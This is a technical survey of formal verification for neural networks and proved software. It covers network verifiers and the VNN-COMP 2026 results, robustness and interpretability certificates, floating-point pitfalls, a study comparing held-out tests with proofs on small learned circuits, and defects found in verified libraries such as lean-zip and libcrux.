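*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that a safety guarantee would need. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For an insulin pump, the model would describe how doses change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would set upper and lower limits. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of crossing a limit is very small.

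In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) argued that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. He reasoned that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical process behaves. Ten computer scientists replied in a letter to the same journal that Fetzer was attacking a caricature. They said that verification shows a program is consistent with its specification under stated assumptions, and that its practitioners did not claim certainty about machines. The two positions are compatible, since the proof of the adder is valid even though a hardware fault could make the computer print the wrong sum.

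Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can build a world model precise enough for a strong proof about the most serious threats from AI, because these involve people, living things and whole societies. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. Dickson also doubted that AI would solve these problems before the threats arrived.

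Supporters of proof reply that a world model can cover a range of possibilities, so it doesn't have to be exact. A proof that holds for the whole range is valid if the truth lies inside it. For the insulin pump, the range might include every plausible response to a dose. This works when the range is narrow. If the model has to allow for anything people might do with a system's advice, the range may be so wide that no useful system could be verified across all of it.

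The disagreement is therefore about how much of the physical world a specification has to describe. A specification for addition describes none of it. Signal's security theorems need a description of what an attacker can do. Cryptographers have spent decades refining such descriptions, but DeepMind still had to leave out attackers who measure a phone's power use. A specification for a general-purpose assistant would have to define harm to people, and faster provers don't make that definition easier to write.

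## Proofs that reach the network itself

Neural network verifiers work directly on a network's weights, so their proofs apply to the network itself, unlike proofs about a program extracted from it. Given a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, a verifier tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. The set is usually infinite, because a network accepts any numbers, including ones that don't represent valid data.

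### Bounding a small network by hand

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the carry in the ripple-carry adder. Let *s* be the sum of the three bits at one position. The network computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*s* − 1), *h*₂ = ReLU(*s* − 2), output = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

When *s* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the output is 0, 0, 1 or 1, which is the right carry.

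Now suppose the bits arrive as slightly noisy signals. They should be 1, 1 and 0, but each may be off by up to 0.1, and the next part of the system treats any output above 0.5 as a carry. We want to prove that the output is above 0.5 for all such inputs. Interval bound propagation does this by computing lower and upper limits for each quantity in turn.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
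| *s* | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| *h*₁ | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| *s* − 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The output's lower limit is the smallest *h*₁ minus the largest *h*₂, or 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is valid but too low to prove the property. The output never falls below 0.7. The method loses accuracy because it treats the two neurons as independent, although *h*₁ is 0.7 only when *s* is 1.7, and *h*₂ is 0.3 only when *s* is 2.3.

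Linear bounds keep track of this dependence by placing straight lines above and below each neuron's output. As *s* goes from 1.7 to 2.3, *h*₂ stays at 0 and then rises to 0.3, so it never goes above the line that joins its two end points, 0.5*s* − 0.85. Since *h*₁ is exactly *s* − 1 in this range,

output ≥ (*s* − 1) − (0.5*s* − 0.85) = 0.5*s* − 0.15 ≥ 0.7.

This proves the property.

Linear bounds can also fall short. Suppose that each input can be anything from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output also stays between 0 and 1. Intervals give limits of −1 and 2, and the best choice of lines gives −1/3 and 4/3. A verifier can then split the problem according to whether each ReLU is off (giving 0) or on (passing its input through):

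- If both are off, the output is 0.
- If only the first is on, the output is *s* − 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If both are on, the output is (*s* − 1) − (*s* − 2) = 1.

The second can't be on while the first is off, so these cases complete the proof. A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2^*n* cases, too many to list for most networks. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which applies linear bounds to a whole group of cases and splits the group only if the bounds are too loose to settle all its cases at once.

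### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver they used in an early test of such methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. It splits ReLUs into cases only when it has to.

The ACAS Xu test uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Five inputs describe the situation of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. One property forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled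 all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks. In all the image benchmarks listed, the property being checked is that small changes to the pixels don't change the label.

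| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

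The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property tested on it. Some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had also removed the problems that a simple method could solve. Transformers are also harder to bound for their size, because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Those in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so these results are far from a proof about a modern language model.

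Verifiers are software, and some of their answers are wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that the proofs are correct, because the benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples and so can't reliably expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, describe an earlier fault in a verifier called Marabou, which relied on an outside optimiser that could report that no counterexample existed when there was one.

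The 2026 organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck, which came second. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The competition doesn't yet require a proof that a separate program can check, the way Lean's kernel checks proofs about code. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

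### Stability is not correctness

The property in the image benchmarks is called local robustness. A network is locally robust for an example *x* with label *y* and a limit *ε* if it gives the label *y* to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of *x* by at most *ε*. Researchers care about this because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image.

A proof of local robustness is much weaker than a proof that a network computes the right function. Suppose a network adds ten-bit numbers, and a verifier proves that noise of up to 0.1 in each bit doesn't change its answers to 1,000 chosen sums. Each of those regions contains only one valid pair of numbers, so the proofs cover only 1,000 of the 1,048,576 pairs. A network that behaved like the faulty adder could pass all 1,000 checks. It could even be provably stable around 341 + 683 while giving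 512 throughout the region, an error that only a comparison with the correct sum, 1,024, would reveal.

Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. One network in Ladner and colleagues' report correctly labelled 83.54% of 10,000 small photographs. Its certified accuracy was 66.04% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled 57.19% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

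Certified accuracy is still a held-out score, although each test covers a small region instead of a single image. Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points therefore applies, and the score can fall if users submit different kinds of image from those in the test set. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) point out in *VeriFlow* that local properties depend on a good dataset, just as statistical testing does.

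The ACAS Xu properties avoid this dependence because people define each property's region by describing a situation. But forbidding one advisory in a situation doesn't establish which of the others is right.

### Proofs over modelled shifts

A limit on how far each pixel can change does not describe snow, fog or a change of camera angle well. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used a second neural network to describe such changes. This generative model, *G*, learns from pairs of original and altered images. It takes an image *x* and a short list of numbers *z*, and produces an altered image. Changing *z* might, for example, make the fog thicker.

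The team connects the generative model to the classifier and treats the two as one network. The verifier then tries to prove that

the classifier labels *G*(*x*, *z*) as *y* for every *z* of size at most *δ*.

The proof covers infinitely many altered images, including ones nobody has generated. Many generative models end with an S-shaped function, which verifiers can't split neatly into "on" and "off" cases, so Wu and colleagues first enclose the curve between straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they check it on the real network. If it arose only because the lines were too loose, they tighten the lines around that point and try again.

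The 2026 competition included 72 problems of this kind, in which a generative model slanted handwritten digits. Six tools solved them all, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

These proofs are limited by the quality of the generative model. If its training data included no images with snow on the camera lens, a proof about the images it generates doesn't cover that case. Even for a change the model has learned, the theory that Wu and colleagues rely on guarantees only that the model can probably produce something close to each real altered image, so the real image may lie just outside the set that the verifier covered. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but point out that a failed proof is still useful, because people can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generative model is at fault.

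*VeriFlow* instead uses a generative model to keep the verifier away from meaningless inputs. Without one, a search for images that a digit classifier labels with low confidence returned pictures of random noise. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a model that also estimates how probable each image is, and restricted the search to the most probable images that together make up a chosen share of the distribution. If the model were exact, a proof covering 99% of the distribution would limit the failure rate to 1%. But if the model gives too little probability to a kind of image that is common in use, the real failure rate could be much higher.

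### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Some researchers try to prove a link between a network and a simpler account of how it works. Extraction methods that check faithfulness by sampling lack such a proof.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify a lower bound on a network's accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. They studied small one-layer, attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates the worst accuracy consistent with both. An unfaithful explanation makes the bound lower and less useful, but not false. Because the calculation uses the real weights, it could never certify the faulty adder as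 more than 99.95% accurate on uniformly random pairs.

The drawback is the computation the proof needs. If the task were to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all 17 million possible lists would give its exact accuracy. An explanation of how the network works can cover many lists in one calculation, for instance by showing that the network always attends most to the largest number. Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network reduced the computation needed for proofs. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounted for. The proof has to assume that each irregularity does as much harm as possible, and these worst cases add up even if the errors would mostly cancel out in practice. The team also couldn't do much to shorten the proof for one part of the network.

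A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce the network's behaviour on some task while the other parts are held at constant values, such as zero. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify circuits by proving that their output scores stay within a chosen tolerance of the whole network's scores for every input in small regions around selected examples.

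The researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. They start with the whole network, remove one part at a time, and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds. They compare this with the usual method, which checks each removal on sampled inputs.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the whole region | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof |
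|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 parts | 19.2 parts |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 parts | 15.8 parts |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 parts | 29.6 parts |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 parts | 6.8 parts |

All the proved circuits held across the whole region and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but the average time to find one ranged from three to fifty minutes. In each row of the table, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, even though the regions were small. This is direct evidence that an explanation can match a network on samples and differ from it nearby. The proof doesn't show that either the network or the circuit gives the right answer, and a circuit is still a set of weights that someone has to interpret.

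*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends related methods to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but relies on a safety multiplier to widen its estimated bounds. Sampling found false certificates with a multiplier of 1.5 but none in 450 checks with a multiplier of 2. The larger multiplier also reduced the share of cases certified at one setting from 54% to 40%. Choosing a multiplier because sampling found no false certificates does not prove that the bounds hold for every input in the region.

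### What BlockCert certifies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with larger language models, including TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and BlockCert produces a certificate for each block. The certificate records how closely the block's outputs match those of an explicit copy. It also contains digital fingerprints of the files, so that anyone can rerun the comparison and confirm the figures.

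The certificates cover only recorded prompts. The basic GPT-2 experiment used two prompts. For TinyLlama, Andric used four short prompts and then ten more varied ones, with 251 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. A block passes if its copy closely reproduces the output for at least 94% of the recorded tokens and meets a similar test of its effect on the model's predictions. Andric calls the result "empirical local soundness" and says it doesn't guarantee anything about unseen inputs.

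BlockCert's "extraction" copies each block's weights directly into a standard format, so it doesn't give the reader a simpler algorithm. The copy and the original differ only in numerical details of how they run, and a close match confirms that the format and its interpreter work on those prompts.

BlockCert includes a general theorem, which Andric proved in Lean. Suppose that the outputs of block *i* and its copy differ by at most *ε*ᵢ on every input, and that neither magnifies a difference between two inputs by more than a factor of *L*ᵢ. Then the outputs of the full model and its copy differ by at most the sum of all the *ε*ᵢ, each multiplied by the *L* factors of every later block.

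The theorem is valid, but the certificates don't establish its first condition, because they measure *ε*ᵢ only on recorded prompts. The estimated limits on *L* are also very large, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric reports in detail. If the other blocks were similar, an error of 0.002 in the first of the 22 blocks would give a bound of more than 10¹⁰⁰, whereas the largest difference in the experiments was about 2.13.

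The certificates take little compute. On a laptop, extracting five blocks took about 30 seconds and rerunning the full copied model took about 16. They provide a reproducible record of a test and would let someone detect a changed file or a copying error, but they should be classed as sampled evidence of faithfulness.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a common format for running networks, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts 100,000,000 from itself first and then adds 1, the answer is 1. A proof that uses exact arithmetic treats the two orders as the same.

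Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a robustness claim. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted robustness claims from a complete verifier, which is designed to settle every problem given enough time. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

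Making the verifier's own calculations more careful doesn't fully solve the problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding a network's exact output and bounding the output it produces when deployed. They built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The order can vary even on one system, because software may combine or schedule the same operations differently from one run to the next (*TAO*, 2025).

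The competition's organisers face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. In 2026 they ran each one with a fixed version of the software and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output missed the specified limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to overrule another tool's proof. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a borderline case could still give a different result on another system.

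In ordinary networks, a wide safety margin helps protect a proof against rounding error. The linear bound for the noisy carry was 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5, and rounding in such a small calculation changes the result by less than a millionth. Networks with very large weights that nearly cancel can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one, so a margin is reliable only if someone has also bounded the rounding error. If a network has few enough possible inputs, testing all of them on the deployed system accounts for rounding.

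## Tests and proofs applied to the same learned programs

Researchers usually either test a learned program or try to prove something about it, so it is hard to tell how often the two methods would disagree. Hara and Watanabe applied both to the same small networks. They chose tasks with an exact rule for the right answer and trained the networks on examples. They then scored each network on held-out data and used an automated checker to try to prove that the network followed the rule on every possible input.

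### Family trees and coloured graphs

Five of the main tasks are about family trees. The network is given the father, mother, son and daughter relations and has to work out, for example, whether a person has a sister or who someone's uncles are. The other five are about directed graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and one-way arrows between them (edges), with some of the vertices coloured red. One task is to determine whether a vertex has exactly two outgoing edges, and another is to determine whether a path of at most six edges leads from one vertex to another.

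The ten tasks come from *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019), which reported 100% accuracy on all ten, including on graphs five times as large as those in training. The researchers wrote that they could not prove this accuracy from the learned rules and had to estimate it by sampling. On a separate task, stacking blocks, one network made no mistakes in 100,000 tests, so they were 99.7% confident that it was at least 99.98% accurate. The exact formula for error-free tests would have given 99.994% at the same confidence, but both figures apply only to puzzles like those in the test.

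Hara and Watanabe added four helper tasks, such as identifying brothers, and trained networks for each of the 14 tasks from ten random starts. The training data for each task contained 256 family trees or graphs of each size (10, 20, 30 and 40 people or vertices).

Each network, called a circuit, has at most 12 hidden units. It runs separately for every person, vertex or pair, always with the same weights, so it works on trees and graphs of any size. It receives information about the rest of the tree or graph through a few fixed operations, such as checking whether at least one object has some property. Once the checker had proved a circuit correct, later circuits could use it as a component. For example, the circuit for maternal great-uncles uses the one for uncles, which uses the one for brothers.

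The declared domain has no size limit. It includes every finite family tree in which each person has at most one father and one mother and nobody is their own ancestor, and every finite graph without an edge from a vertex to itself. Nobody could test all of these inputs, so the proof has to reduce them to a manageable number of cases.

### From weights to a formula

The checker first extracts a logical formula from the circuit and proves that the formula and circuit always agree. Like other neural network verifiers, it calculates upper and lower limits for each number in the network. It also records the logical condition under which each set of limits applies.

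One of the circuits for "has a father" has 55 active connections. It first gives each person four internal values, and it turns every non-negative number into +1 and every negative number into −1. The checker shows that the numbers behind these four values lie between 7.95 and 9.25 in every family tree, so all four values start at +1. The next step checks for a father and produces 0 if the person has none in the tree and about 0.482 otherwise, so only two cases remain, however large the tree is.

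In each case the circuit calculates four new numbers, turns them into values *s*₁ to *s*₄, and combines them into a final score:

score ≈ 2.32*s*₁ + 2.32*s*₂ − 4.79*s*₃ − 7.13*s*₄ − 1.16.

| Quantity | No father | Father |
|---|---|---|
| Number behind *s*₁ | 7.636, so +1 | 7.731, so +1 |
| Number behind *s*₂ | 3.597, so +1 | 5.918, so +1 |
| Number behind *s*₃ | 0.005, so +1 | −8.006, so −1 |
| Number behind *s*₄ | 0.152, so +1 | −7.123, so −1 |
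| Final score | −8.435 | 15.392 |

A negative score means "no" and any other score means "yes". The checker's limits on each score are 0.0001 apart, close enough to make the sign certain. The circuit therefore answers "yes" exactly when the person has a father.

The number that determines *s*₃ is barely above zero when there is no father. If it fell below zero, the score would be about 1.14 and the circuit would wrongly answer "yes". The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Hara and Watanabe note that a guarantee for the running program would also need a proved limit on rounding errors.

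A circuit that counts edges takes more cases to check. It adds about 0.482 for each edge, up to a maximum total of 8. Seventeen edges reach this limit, since 17 × 0.482 is about 8.2. The checker therefore considers each count from 0 to 16 separately and treats 17 or more as a single case, which covers graphs of every size.

Networks that work on graphs generally can't be reduced to such a short list of cases. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) proves that no procedure can verify certain properties of graph classifiers when the graphs have no size limit. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* that networks with fixed-precision numbers can be verified in principle, but too slowly in the worst case to be practical. Hara and Watanabe avoid these obstacles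 by using two-valued states, capped counts and a fixed number of steps, and by allowing the checker to return no verdict.

### From the formula to every graph

The checker must then prove that the extracted formula is equivalent to the target. For "has a father", the two are the same once the checker removes a redundant term. In the less simple task about paths of at most six edges, the target formula looks for a path of at most four edges, or for one of at most four edges followed by one of at most two. One circuit had learned to look for the shorter part first.

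If the learned formula is true for two vertices in a graph with a million vertices, there must be a path of at most six edges between them. The formula remains true if everything is deleted except that path, which has at most seven vertices. If the target is true in this small graph, it is also true in the original, because restoring the deleted vertices and edges can't break the path. Any large graph in which only the learned formula is true would therefore contain a small graph with the same disagreement. The checker goes through the possible small graphs, finds no such disagreement, and repeats the argument with the two formulas exchanged.

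This reasoning fails for a formula that requires an edge to be absent, because deleting edges can make such a formula true. If the checker can't simplify that requirement away, it returns no verdict. For formulas that count one type of edge, the checker instead compares the two formulas' answers at every count up to the point after which neither answer can change.

### Where the verdicts differed

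Hara and Watanabe tested the final circuit from each of the 140 attempts on 1,140 held-out trees or graphs with up to 500 people or vertices. They didn't use the results to choose circuits or decide when to stop training. For tasks about pairs, each circuit gave about 2.85 million yes-or-no answers. Answers from the same graph are not independent, so it is safer to count graphs. By the 3/*k* rule, a circuit that made no errors in this test would get at least one answer wrong in at most about 0.26% of graphs drawn from the same mixture.

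| Held-out result | Proved correct | Counterexample found | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 96 | 0 | 12 | 108 |
| At least one error | 0 | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Total | 96 | 18 | 26 | 140 |

In held-out testing, 108 circuits made no errors. The checker proved 96 of them correct and found no counterexample for the other 12. All 18 circuits with counterexamples had already made errors in the test. The two methods therefore differ only on the 12 unproved circuits.

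At least two of those 12 are wrong. One was trained to recognise vertices with exactly one outgoing edge, and the other to recognise vertices with exactly two. Both also learned an unnecessary condition, that the graph must contain at least one vertex that isn't red. If every vertex is red, they output "no" for all of them, including those with the right number of outgoing edges.

The test graphs were very unlikely to reveal this. Each vertex was red with probability 1/4, so a ten-vertex graph was entirely red with probability 1/4¹⁰, or one in 1,048,576. A tester would need about 3.1 million ten-vertex graphs for a 95% chance of seeing one, and the held-out data contained 256. Larger graphs are even less likely to be entirely red, with a probability of about one in 10²⁴ for 40 vertices. The training data almost certainly had no such graph either, so the random start determined whether a circuit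 learned the extra condition. If red marked a property shared by all of a user's vertices, these circuits would miss every vertex they were meant to find.

Hara and Watanabe discovered the two faults by reading the extracted formulas after the experiment. The checker had stopped because the formulas combined a count with a condition on colour, which its counting method doesn't support. The researchers then confirmed the faults by building all-red graphs and running the saved circuits on them.

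A third circuit in this group is correct. Its formula for "exactly two outgoing edges" has five alternatives, each of which also depends on how many vertices are identical to the given vertex. That number is always one, so four of the alternatives can never apply, and the remaining one is the target. The checker detected two different counts and stopped before making this simplification.

The other nine remain undecided. All are from family tasks, with five for sisters, two for brothers and two for maternal great-uncles. A developer relying on the held-out data would have accepted between two and 11 wrong circuits out of 108, while one requiring a proof would have rejected at least one correct circuit.

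The checker can return "no verdict" even when a circuit is badly wrong. One circuit for grandparents had learned to answer "yes" for any two people unless the first was a parent of the second. It got about 96% of the held-out test answers wrong, but the checker returned no verdict because the circuit's formula contained a negated relation.

The proofs left relatively few circuits undecided partly because Hara and Watanabe designed the training to make the circuits easier to check. They removed connections to reduce the number of cases and penalised numbers whose signs were hard to determine. Seven circuits passed only after a final round of removing connections.

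A proof is also equally valid however many attempts failed before it, whereas choosing the best of ten circuits by a held-out score would weaken the resulting bound. Only one of ten attempts at the circuit for sisters succeeded, and the circuit for brothers did no better. The correctness of the chosen circuits mattered because later circuits reused them and would have inherited any mistakes.

### A score that rises as the task gets easier

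The ten circuits for paths of at most six edges gave the right answer for 97.56% of all test pairs. But the checker proved only two of the circuits correct and found counterexamples for the other eight.

The circuits' accuracy rose from 81.28% on graphs with ten vertices to 100% on graphs with 500. The problems became easier as the graphs grew, because a short path connects almost any two vertices in a large random graph. At 500 vertices, the right answer was "yes" for all 9,980,000 pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would also have scored 100%. These graphs supplied 40% of the test answers because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of vertices. Without them, the circuits' overall accuracy falls to 95.9%.

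Accuracy over pairs is also a poor measure of how many graphs a circuit gets entirely right. The saved error counts show only that between 22% and 90% of the graphs were entirely right. Sparse graphs, where both answers are common, would be a better test of whether the circuits have learned the rule.

Each of the eight faulty circuits made at least one error on the held-out data, which was enough to expose them. A developer with a pass mark of, say, 95% would still have accepted some of them.

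### Four checkers compared

A full proof needs the target rule. Hara and Watanabe ran a second experiment, with two simpler tasks, to see how weaker checks compare. In "reversal", a circuit was given two vertices and had to report whether an edge led from the second to the first. In "symmetrization", it had to report whether there was an edge in either direction. They trained each circuit on a single graph with three vertices, which many different rules could fit, and checked it up to three times during training.

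They compared four checkers:

- The first compares the circuit's formula with the target and shows the target formula.
- The second makes the same exact comparison but keeps the target formula hidden.
- The third checks only a partial specification. Adding edges must never change a "yes" to a "no", and for symmetrization the order of the two vertices must not matter.
- The fourth compares the circuit's answers with the right ones on eight fixed graphs of four vertices.

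An exact check is easy for these tasks. A circuit's answer can depend only on whether each of the two possible edges exists and whether each vertex is red. That gives 16 combinations, and a circuit that is right on all of them is right for every pair of vertices in every graph.

The researchers did 160 runs, using ten random starts and two tasks, with feedback on or off. Feedback meant adding the checker's counterexamples to the training data. The table shows the results with feedback, out of ten runs in each case.

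| Checker | Reversal: accepted | Reversal: wrong | Symmetrization: accepted | Symmetrization: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, target shown or hidden | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Partial specification | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Eight fixed graphs | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

All 20 circuits satisfied the partial specification, although 12 were wrong. Even a circuit that always outputs "no" satisfies it. The check was complete, so the wrong circuits passed only because the specification left too much out.

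The eight graphs contain 96 ordered pairs of vertices, but two wrong rules still passed the tests on them. At least one of the 16 combinations must have been missing from the graphs. The graphs were also no longer held-out data once their counterexamples had been used in training.

Feedback from the exact checkers raised the number of correct circuits from five to eight for reversal and from two to five for symmetrization. Showing the target formula made no difference, because the training method didn't use it. For symmetrization, the eight graphs led to seven correct circuits, two more than with the exact checkers, perhaps because their counterexamples were more useful for training. With ten runs per case, these differences could easily be due to chance. A checker can also provide useful training examples and still be unreliable at deciding what to accept.

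### When people write the reference answer

In the main experiment, as in the extraction studies, the researchers already had the rule. It gave the tests and proofs a reliable standard for correct answers. Hara and Watanabe accept that running or compiling the known formula is a practical alternative to their circuits, but they didn't compare the two. They suggest that proved circuits could serve as components of larger database queries.

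Answer keys for more practical tasks are less reliable. BIRD is a benchmark for systems that turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Each question has a human-written reference query. The usual test runs the generated and reference queries on one database and counts the generated query as correct if the results match.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used an automated solver to look for another database on which a system's query and the reference query give different results, then ran both queries on it to confirm the difference. Under this check, the accuracy of the system that had scored highest on the usual test fell from 71.32% to 57.82%, because 207 of its roughly 1,100 passing queries disagreed with the reference on some other database. Unlike the proofs about circuits, this search covers only tables with at most five rows, so finding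 no disagreement doesn't prove that two queries are equivalent.

Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of these disagreements by hand. The generated query was at fault in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%, while most of the rest came from mistakes in the reference query. One question asked for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level. The reference query should have excluded two codes for normal results, but a logic error made it exclude only one. The generated and reference queries both returned 28 August 1989 on the test database, which hid the mistake.

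On 36 questions, all ten systems in the study produced queries that passed the usual test but differed from the reference on some other database. The reference was wrong in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the generated queries were wrong in two. If a system had matched one of the 31 faulty references exactly, a proof of equivalence would have certified an incorrect query.

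## Defects found in and around proved software

Software can fail in use even when the proof about it is valid. The fault may be in code that nobody proved, in a specification that is wrong or incomplete, or in the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes without proving. The trusted base includes the compiler, the proof checker and the runtime, which is the code that manages memory and files while a program runs. A fault in the proof checker can cause it to accept a proof of a false statement. Researchers found defects in all these places in 2026, often with the help of AI agents.

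### An attack on a proved compression program

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems covers every piece of data smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level:

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*.

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. By itself, the theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced, so it doesn't apply to files from other programs, damaged files or files an attacker has built. It also sets no limit on running time or memory. The agents proved other properties of the compression and decompression code, but nothing about the module that opens ZIP archives.

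*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, in case the agent gave up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files based on known faults in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults, such as reads past the end of an array, in lean-zip's own code.

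The 3/*k* rule doesn't apply to these clean runs because fuzzers don't draw inputs the way users do, so the runs don't establish an error rate below one in 35 million. Fuzzers that check for crashes can also miss wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show how much the theorems contributed, either. Claude credited the code's memory safety to Lean's type system, which also protects Lean programs without correctness proofs.

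The fuzzers did crash the archive module. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program checks the size first and handles such an archive safely.

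Earlier studies of proved software also found faults in the unproved parts. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, using Csmith, which generates random C programs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers over a network. They traced the bugs to false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly at the boundary between proved and unproved code.

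### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, an encryption library written in Rust. The library's developers have proved parts of it correct using F*, a language with a built-in proof checker. In February 2026, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, reported several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. The firm's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) contrasts these vulnerabilities with Cryspen's description of libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance".

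One of the most serious vulnerabilities was in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages. It used a 32-bit counter to give each message a different number, and the counter returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages. With some encryption methods, an attacker can use two messages with the same number to recover their contents or forge other messages.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) replied that the company's guarantees apply only to verified modules, which its code repositories list. Bhargavan discussed two recent bugs, both in unverified code. One was in fallback code that Bhargavan had written for a particular type of processor and that never ran on the machines used to test it. The other was in a wrapper around older, verified code. Bhargavan said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, that libcrux was still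 in pre-release, and that its unverified parts needed careful testing.

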